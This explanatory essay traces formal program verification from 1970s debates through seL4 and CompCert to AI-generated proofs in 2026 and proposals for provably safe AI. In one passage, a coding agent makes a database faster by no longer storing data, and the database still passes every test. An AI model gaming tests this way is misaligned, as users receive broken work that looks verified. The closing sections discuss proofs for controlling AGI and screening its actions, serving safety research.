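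The prediction about cost failed if the deadline counts, although the blog Wordyard (2006) judged that it "essentially came true". Cutting labor to 5% means a twentyfold gain in productivity, but Green and colleagues estimated in 1983 that better languages and management had only doubled it. The prediction about bugs failed too, as McCarthy's admission in 1978 shows. Dijkstra had foreseen one reason, warning that programming would stay difficult because programmers with better tools would take on harder problems.

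### The attack of 1979

By the end of the 1970s, verification had produced proofs of small algorithms but no proof of a working system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that it would never produce one. They pointed out that mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because somebody has published a proof. A false proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a result after many of them have read it, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in other work.

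De Millo and his colleagues thought that nobody would read and check a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof.

The journal published the responses in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), by Pomerantz, Glazer and others. Many respondents were delighted, but one believer in verification replied at length. He compared a verifier to a compiler, since nobody reads the output of either. He also calculated that a computer could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in less than two hours. He was right that nobody has to read a proof that a trusted checker has confirmed, but people still have to examine the checker and the specification.

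The critics had a stronger case about specifications. They noted that the French national railroad's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, and that user interfaces and error messages made up more than half the code of a typical working system. The same correspondent agreed that no proof could show what users wanted, and said that most people in the field had believed otherwise until about two years earlier. He predicted that bugs in verified programs would be like a program sending out a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

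Another letter, by Richard Hill of a market research company, suggested that such mistakes were the larger problem. He cited a survey of 69 organizations that spent 48% of their staff's hours maintaining and improving existing programs. Only 17% of that time went to emergency fixes and routine debugging. Proofs that eliminated all of this work would have saved about 8% of all staff hours, not counting debugging during the original development.

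The remaining dispute was about scale. Supporters of verification expected to prove large systems correct by combining proofs of their parts. De Millo and colleagues answered that changing a single line can break a program unpredictably, so there was no reason to think a proof would still hold after even a small change. Their opponent replied that a program with a main part and ten subroutines needs eleven proofs, and that the proofs of unchanged subroutines remain valid.

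Critics also made forecasts. De Millo and his colleagues wrote that verification was "bound to fail", and believed it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task. They had good evidence that nobody had yet verified such a system, but not that it was impossible.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI, compared an unproved program with a conjecture in mathematics. He wanted the journal to require, for each program it published, an argument for its correctness as convincing as an ordinary mathematical proof. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that the critics had attacked a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he conceded that there had been "quite a few" of them.

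### Missile defense and physical machines

In 1985, David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could make this software trustworthy. It would have to recognize and track weapons and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change. Its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He thought proofs would not help, because nobody could write a specification to prove the program against.

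An official advisory panel, the Eastport group, replied that the software was feasible if the system consisted of loosely connected parts that could work independently. This would have limited the damage from a fault in one part, but the designers still would not have known what enemy decoys would look like. The government ended the program in 1993 without deploying such a shield, so neither side's forecast was tested. Parnas did not oppose mathematical methods in general, and he later advised on the inspection of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear power station, where engineers could write down precisely what a much smaller program had to do.

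The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but that a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show that the computer behaves as the proof assumes. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

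Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Their side had the reasonable answer that careful researchers already stated these limits. Hoare had written in 1969 that the reliability of the electronics would always limit confidence in a proved program. The claim that *Program Verification* reported for one Fortran verifier applied only to machines that followed the Fortran standard and met certain conditions on arithmetic accuracy.

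Fetzer was right about what a proof covers, but the same limit applies to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand. His distinction matters most when somebody presents a proof about a model as if it covered the product.

### VIPER

VIPER was a microprocessor that the British defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed for equipment that could kill people if it failed. Cullyer explained in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented ordinary microprocessors imprecisely and changed their internal design while still selling them. VIPER would have a simple design, a formal specification and, as a 1988 advertisement promised, "a proof that the chip conforms to it". In April 1988 a minister told the UK Parliament that he expected critical defence equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

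In a review commissioned by NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that the designers had described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level defined what each instruction does. The "major state" level divided an instruction into phases, the block level described components such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest level described individual logic gates. Proving that the gates carried out the instructions correctly would have required a proof linking each level to the one below it.

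| Levels compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and major states | A hand proof, then a machine-checked proof | The first proof was invalid; the second was complete but not part of the final argument |
| Instructions and blocks | Machine-assisted proof | Unfinished |
| Blocks and gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

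Avra Cohn of Cambridge University produced the only complete machine-checked proof of Viper. She stated clearly in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* that it covered only the first two levels. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps of logic. In the process, she found that the major-state description checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one the chip had just fetched. The earlier hand proof had missed this mistake, which was in the description but not in the chips.

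The top-level specification also left out what happens when the memory fails to respond in time, although the chip was supposed to stop safely in that case. It did not cover negative numbers either, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added two signed numbers correctly. Brock and Hunt called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". They worked for a company that had developed a rival verified processor, but Cohn had already reached a similar conclusion. VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, admitted these gaps in his foreword to their report. Citing Fetzer, he wrote that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device.

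The chip may have been very good. The ministry told Parliament in May 1991 that nobody had found an error in its design, and that its makers had documented and tested it more rigorously than any other microprocessor on sale (Hansard, 1991). But none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the technology, sued the ministry over the claims of proof but went into liquidation before the case came to trial. Hansard records a question from a member of Parliament about its liquidators. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

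Hardware nevertheless became one of the most successful areas for formal verification. In 1994, a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million, and chip makers then used proofs much more widely, particularly for arithmetic. The tools have also become easier to use. The University of Oxford reports that its proof for a recent processor core, CHERIoT-Ibex, began as an undergraduate project. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* still warns against relying on any single verification technique.

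### Hoare's reassessment

In 1996, Hoare published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Programs had become far larger than formal methods could comfortably handle, and people used them in critical systems, but they caused fewer disasters than he had expected. He credited ordinary engineering. Companies reviewed designs, tested programs heavily, corrected errors that users reported, and added extra checks to keep one fault from bringing down a whole system.

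In another paper that year, he recalled that researchers had expected programmers to welcome formal methods, and called himself "the most mistaken among them". He thought most serious failures came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, which proofs of code don't address.

Some of the theory had proved useful in testing. *Assertions* (Hoare, 2003) described assertions as formulas that should be true whenever the program reaches them, like the invariant in the division program. They can form the basis of a proof, but most programmers use them in testing, where the program reports an error if an assertion is false.

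### The grand challenge

In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare called the early attempts at automatic verification "premature" but argued that computers and provers had improved greatly in the 35 years since. He wanted a compiler that would check the correctness of every program it translated. In 2005, he and the computer scientist Jayadev Misra expanded this into a proposal for an international project, Verified Software, which they expected to take about 15 years. The project would produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools that could handle large programs, and a collection of verified programs to replace unverified ones in everyday use.

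This forecast is better than "eventually" because it includes specific results and a time period. By 2020, the project had fallen well short. Researchers had good theories for many features of programming languages, but no single theory that covered them all. They also had several strong tools, each with its own language and users. Verified programs had replaced unverified ones in a few places, such as some of the encryption code in Firefox and Chrome. Ordinary compilers still did not check whether programs were correct, and most software had no proof.

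The project had no central budget large enough for its goals, so lack of money may explain part of the shortfall. But its supporters knew from the start that they would depend on many separate funding sources.

### What researchers did prove

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the compiler CompCert, says that for 40 years most computer scientists had dismissed proved programs as unrealistic. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, which does what McCarthy had hoped for in 1962. It translates most of the C language into machine-level code, and a computer-checked proof shows that the translation preserves the program's behavior. If CompCert successfully translates a C program whose behavior the language defines, the machine-level code does only what the original program allows.

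Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs. On one type of processor, the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at a common setting. CompCert does not prove that the original program is correct, so a C program that sends out checks for $0.00 will still do so after translation.

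The same year, an Australian team led by Gerwin Klein published a proof about seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the central program that controls other programs' access to the memory and the processor. The proof shows that seL4's code does only what its specification allows, which rules out crashes and many common security flaws. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. Roughly nine of the 20 went into reusable tools and methods, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would take eight person-years in total, including the proof.

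Testing and early use had revealed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

De Millo and his colleagues were wrong that nobody could verify a useful system. Their imaginary program needed about 67 lines of proof for each line of code, but seL4 needed 23. They were partly right about changes to verified software. One new feature that affected many parts of the seL4 kernel changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a year of one person's work. Most of the old proof remained usable, as their opponent had predicted, but the work was out of proportion to the change.

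The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the system, and the hardware were all correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C code. They also proved that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data, but not that it prevents every timing leak, in which a program learns a secret from how long something takes.

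DARPA, formerly called ARPA, tried such methods on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and later of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. They used seL4 to keep critical software separate from the rest, and wrote other critical parts in languages designed to prevent memory errors. They did not prove the entire flight software correct.

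DARPA then hired professional attackers. In one test, they failed to break into the drone despite having six weeks and full access to its source code. On the helicopter, they started with control of an unprotected part of the system that ran the camera. They could crash that part but could not get from there into the flight controls. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since a better team might succeed. But these attacks tested the actual machines, including assumptions on which the proofs depended. The program's leaders credited its success partly to faster computers and better automation, and partly to developing code and proofs together, as Dijkstra had recommended in 1972.

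### Where the remaining faults were

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Over three years they found more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or produced wrong code (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). CompCert had errors too, but only outside the part that had been proved correct.

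Some of the errors were in the unproved first stage, which interprets the C text, so Leroy extended the proof to cover more of that stage. Others came from the specification of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, although the assembler caught it. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no case in which it produced wrong code. They had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, and those are the stages that CompCert's proof covered.

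Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three proved distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate and have to stay consistent even if some fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they reported 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the operating system, the network or stored files.
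- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools that ran the proofs.

Some of the bugs were serious enough to crash servers or produce wrong answers. In one system, the verification tool could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed. None of the bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, where designers of such systems often make subtle mistakes.

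Only three of the 16 bugs were in the specifications, where the correspondent who in 1979 predicted checks for $0.00 had expected the faults of verified programs to be. Most occurred where proved code met unproved code, because somebody had wrongly assumed how the other side behaved, for example how the operating system handles a file after a crash. Fonseca and his colleagues built testing tools for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

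## How far has AI removed the cost of proof?

CompCert and seL4 showed that people could prove useful software correct, but only with years of expert work. AI has since made proofs much easier to find. In 2026, AI agents proved properties of widely used programs, in one case within four weeks. These proofs cover only the properties people asked for, and AI has done less to reduce the work of choosing and stating them.

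### Why language models suit proof search

Language models make mistakes, so people have to review the code these models write. Mistakes matter much less in a proof, because a small trusted program can check it. If a model makes up a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore called writing proofs one of the best applications for language models.

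A checker can turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them will include a correct proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, somebody might have to read 500 plausible arguments to find a correct one.

Language models also have some of the judgment that the provers of the 1970s lacked. They were trained on many proofs by induction, so they can often guess the stronger statement that such a proof needs, and a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

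When the checker rejects a proof, it reports where the proof failed, and the model can use this to repair the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 worked this way with Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. In less than 30 minutes, the model built an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an openly published processor design, and proved properties of the interpreter.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

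In early 2025, finding the proof was still by far the hardest part for AI. *VERINA* (2025) tested models on small programming tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and scored code, specifications and proofs separately. To count as correct, a specification had to be sound (ruling out every wrong output) and complete (allowing every right one). With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a correct specification 51.0% of the time, but found a proof only 3.6% of the time.

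*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust), and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because some tools find more of the proof automatically. Dafny hands the statements it has to prove to an automatic solver. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often still have to add hints, such as a loop invariant, when the solver can't finish a proof. In Lean, the model usually has to write out much more of the argument.

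The vericoding study also reported that AI's success rate at proving existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In these tests, the model receives a program and its specification and only has to add the missing hints. But the two figures are not directly comparable. The 68% was the score of a single model, while the newer figure counts a program as proved if any of the models managed it. The best single model scored 89.2%, so progress was still fast. The gap between the best model and all of them together was wider on some other tasks:

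| Tasks | What the model had to write | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 782 existing programs in Dafny | Hints for the proof | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| 157 Verina tasks, in Dafny | Program and proof | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| The same tasks, in Verus | Program and proof | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| 4,006 tasks in Lean from a collection called FVAPPS | Program and proof | 38.0% | 41.8% |

Adding a plain English description to the formal specification did not help models solve the Verina tasks. The share of tasks that at least one model solved stayed about the same in Dafny and fell from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus.

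Scores have since risen sharply. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, with up to 50 model calls per task and a tool for searching Lean's library of mathematical results. Much of this gain came from the extra attempts and the search tool, since leading American models did about as well as before when they had to answer without reasoning first. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the 27% of 2025, but it shows that models can now solve nearly all of these problems if they have enough time.

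Most of these tasks are small and self-contained, but proofs about real software have to fit an existing project's definitions and conventions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore also used Dalek Bench, which tests whether models can complete or repair Lean proofs inside such a project. Stronger evidence comes from programs that people already use.

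### The compiled code of 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest such project so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, in which small test programs pass generated inputs to a library. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because the number of inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

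Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned these test programs into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude then proved that 239 of the programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The proofs are about machine code, so unlike the first proof of seL4, they hold even if the compiler made a mistake. People still have to trust Rocq, which checked the proofs, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

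Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allocated memory. Trying to prove a program safe is a good way to find such bugs. If some input makes the program crash, no proof exists, and the step where the proof fails often shows which input to try.

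The main limitation is that few people run the exact programs the proofs cover. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the usual basic code library on Linux. The proofs cover RISC-V versions linked to musl, a simpler library. On an ordinary laptop, the same source code becomes different machine code, so the proofs don't apply. The bug fixes are more widely useful, because a mistake in the source code usually affects every version.

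The property is also weak. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could meet the specification, unless the test program checked the output. The proofs don't cover functions that the test programs never call.

In one case, Claude proved much more. It proved that the Linux kernel's own code for zlib, a common format for compressed data, follows RFC 1950, the format's published standard. Here too, nobody had to write the requirements from scratch, because engineers had agreed on them decades earlier.

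### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied AI to a program whose correctness is harder to state. The messaging app Signal uses a protocol, or set of rules, by which two phones agree on secret keys and encrypt messages. Even if the rules are secure, a mistake in the code can expose the messages. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

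The proof is reportedly more than three million lines of Lean, though EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. Either is far more than a person could read.

Human experts decided what to prove, and AI agents found the proofs in four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of the proof files, people still had to review tens of thousands of lines, and a mistake in those lines could make the rest of the proof worthless.

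DeepMind also tested whether its specification could detect real mistakes. In a separate copy of the code, its researchers put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the copy was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, which could have meant only that the agents hadn't searched for long enough. It also shows that the specification isn't trivial, since a trivial one would have accepted the faulty code. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the specification could still miss other kinds of bug.

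The proof covers a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library that code comes from. It also can't protect messages on a phone that's already been hacked. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) points out that the DeepMind team itself specified the security properties. The team has published the proof files, so outsiders can run the checker and examine those properties.

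Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the same protocol from its source code. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, is working on it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. They plan to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and then prove properties of the translation. The proofs should be shorter than proofs about machine code, but the result will also depend on Aeneas and the Rust compiler being correct.

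### A proof for ordinary processors

The security companies Zellic and V12 have started verifying programs for x86 processors, which Anthropic and Theorem left out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that uses glibc. They announced it in October 2026, having started only in mid-September, and used leading AI models guided by human experts.

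Even simple programs are complicated on such a system. Before the main part of a program begins, glibc runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, but the version that glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

Zellic proved that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, although it limits what the program can do before then, such as what it can print. It also assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test system, that every request to Linux for memory succeeds, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

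This result is much smaller than the proofs for 123 libraries, but it suggests that moving from RISC-V to x86 mostly just requires more work. Much of that work has to be done only once, because later proofs can reuse the same model of the processor.

### Larger proofs in mathematics

The clearest evidence of how large AI's proofs can get comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but human proofs skip many steps that a checker needs. Mathematicians began a project in 2024 to fill in those steps and expected it to take years, but dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days.

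The finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), or about 460 for every line of the finished proof, so most of their output must have been reasoning and discarded attempts.

More computing power alone was not enough. In their first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next. A person occasionally told them which parts to work on first.

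In a smaller, less expensive experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions over three days to produce a checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

These results show that AI can build proofs with millions of connected steps. They are weaker evidence about software, because mathematicians had already written the main arguments and agreed on what the theorems meant. Nobody has an agreed one-line statement of what Signal or a cash machine should do. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, fits on one line, and an automatic comparison confirmed that Claude had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib.

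### How much cheaper proofs have become

The length of a proof is a poor measure of the effort it takes. Claude's proofs had about 33 lines for each machine instruction in the program OpenNET describes, while seL4's had 23 for each line of C. But a line of C usually becomes several instructions, and the seL4 proof shows much more than that a program doesn't crash. Length also mattered more when experts had to write every line themselves.

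Estimates of working time are more useful. Lean FRO describes a project to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for digital assets. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs with unsafe references to data. The work took 27 working days with AI's help and was estimated to take five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work roughly four to five times as fast, but nobody did the same work without AI to check.

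DeepMind claims a larger saving for Signal. According to Schock, the company says AlphaProof Code took four weeks, while similar tasks used to take teams of experts years. The four weeks may not include all the preparation, such as deciding what to prove and building the tools, which made up a large part of the effort for seL4.

There is no fair figure yet for how much AI has reduced the cost of verifying a line of code. A fair comparison would need the same program, the same specification and a full count of people's time and computing costs. But AI has clearly made some proofs practical that nobody would have paid experts to write. For example, no company would have spent several person-years proving that a free library for reading XML files never crashes.

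### What a checked proof leaves out

One of the most quoted AI proofs is about lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. According to de Moura, the creator of Lean, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the library from C and then proved this theorem:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original at every compression level, for all data smaller than one gigabyte.

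A pair of programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. The evidence that the converted library compresses data comes from zlib's test suite, which it passed, and not from the proof.

The blog kirancodes.me describes how its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues had likewise found that most of the bugs in verified systems were in the unproved code around them.

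Proof files can also contain assumptions that are easy to miss. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a proof can pass the checker and still depend on something false. Anthropic confirmed that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms. Software projects often need more assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a claim that SP1, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, was formally verified. The proofs assumed that Lean was correct, as nearly all such proofs do, but also that memory behaved consistently, certain lookup tables were right, and the mechanism joining separately proved parts worked. The announcement had listed these limitations, but a reader who saw only the words "formally verified" would not have known about them.

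In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things. The phrase could describe a library that never crashes, a messaging program that keeps its messages secret, or a compression program that might not compress anything.

### Who writes the specification

AI can write both proofs and specifications, but it has a worse record with specifications. In the Verina test, the best model got only about half of its specifications right. Silva and colleagues found that most of the specifications labelled strong in one collection were weak. Today's models probably write better specifications than the best model of early 2025 did. But models became so good at proofs with the help of checkers that reject faulty ones. No checker can reject a specification for failing to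 match what the user wants, so a person has to notice the mismatch.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to translate a cryptography paper into Lean. The definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs, and people had to compare each one with the original paper. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, so the researchers spent most of their time revising them until a human reviewer could follow them.

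*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a successful case. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe some of the company's software formally. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accepted that the bugs were real, but pointed out that finding them did not show the rest of the code was correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but Succinct's experience supports their view.

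Tests can have gaps like those in specifications. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by changing it so that it no longer stored the data. The changed database passed every test. Requiring a proof would have stopped the agent only if the specification had said that the database must keep what users put in it.

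With a good specification, a proof can make such changes safer. An agent could try many ways of speeding up lean-zip and keep only the ones where it can still prove that decompression restores the original data. Lorica suggests that proofs could speed up AI programming for this reason.

People can avoid writing a specification by deriving it from something that already exists, as Anthropic and Theorem did with Google's test programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* does this for translating code from Rocq to Lean. A tool reads the original program and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. The AI then has to write a translation and prove the theorem. The same tool works for simple and complicated programs, so people don't have to write a separate specification for each one.

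Theorem Labs argues that this could cover much of ordinary programming, because many changes to a large program are supposed to leave most of its behavior unchanged. But a translation that preserves a program's behavior also preserves its bugs. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to decide what it should do.

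## What is now forecast for provable guarantees on advanced AI?

Most of the proofs that AI wrote in 2026 are about ordinary software, such as compression libraries and messaging code. Some researchers expect proofs to do much more: protect DNA laboratories and power grids, screen an AI system's actions before it takes them, or cover the AI system itself. One of these forecasts can come true while the others fail.

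### Forecasts about ordinary software

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that formal verification would go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He also found it easy to imagine AI fully automating the writing of proofs within a few years. For most software, he argued, the expected cost of bugs had been lower than that of the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and also to increase the need for them, since he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

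He expected writing specifications to still take expertise, but much less time than writing proofs by hand. He suspected the main obstacle would soon be cultural, because people would be slow to realize that the methods had become practical.

A year later, the part of Kleppmann's forecast about proofs looks right. AI agents verified Signal's core protections in four weeks, although people chose what to prove. But Kleppmann didn't define "mainstream", so nobody can say when his main prediction has come true. A threshold, such as a certain share of new code coming with a checked proof, would make it testable.

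In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers in the field expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs. That was roughly right, since Claude agents finished their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also said that in two years an AI tool "may be able" to turn a specification into a verified program for controlling an industrial process in an afternoon. That wording makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Claude has built and verified a small interpreter in less than 30 minutes, but the Signal proof took weeks.

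Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a "potential positive scenario" for 2025, in which groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 to write verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. This did not happen. In October 2026, Anthropic was still reporting hundreds of newly found bugs in widely used libraries. But they offered the scenario to show what people could prepare for, which is a weaker claim than a prediction.

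### The "only path" to controllable AGI

The boldest of these forecasts is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that building AGI that provably meets requirements set by people would "soon be technically feasible" and was the only way to guarantee that AGI is safe and controlled.

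They gave no date for "soon", but their argument implies that the guarantees would have to arrive before AGI. They cited median forecasts of 2027 and 2032 for AGI, depending on the definition.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from a 1998 thesis by George Necula. Each program comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted to extend this to physical machines. Suppose terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would not design the virus, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones' control system would run without a proof of safety.

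Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect to verify large neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, because their inner workings seemed too messy. They proposed training a neural network on a task and then turning what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. The network might write this code itself, or another AI could work out the network's method by examining its inner workings, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that a network might have to reach AGI before it could explain its own knowledge in code, and noted that some researchers thought this would be too late.

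They based the "only path" claim partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reasoned that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI might find.

The theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. The proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a system might be safe even though nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but replied that people would then have to rely on evidence that a hostile AGI could manipulate. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that one will come soon. Their wording also became more cautious, from "the only path" in the paper's title to "may be the only guaranteed solution" in its summary.

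### How guaranteed safe AI would work

In May 2024, Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 other researchers, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They argued that these proposals could plausibly provide strong guarantees for advanced AI, but gave no date for the whole system. They forecast only that one part, an AI that translates mathematics into formal language and proves it at an expert level, might be possible "in the coming years".

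The design has three components. An AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid shows how they fit together.

The world model describes how the grid responds to each action the AI might take, such as starting a power station. It also has to represent what engineers don't know, such as tomorrow's weather, using probabilities or, where those are unknown too, a range of possibilities that the proof must cover in full.

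The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research program, gave an example that amounts to this:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

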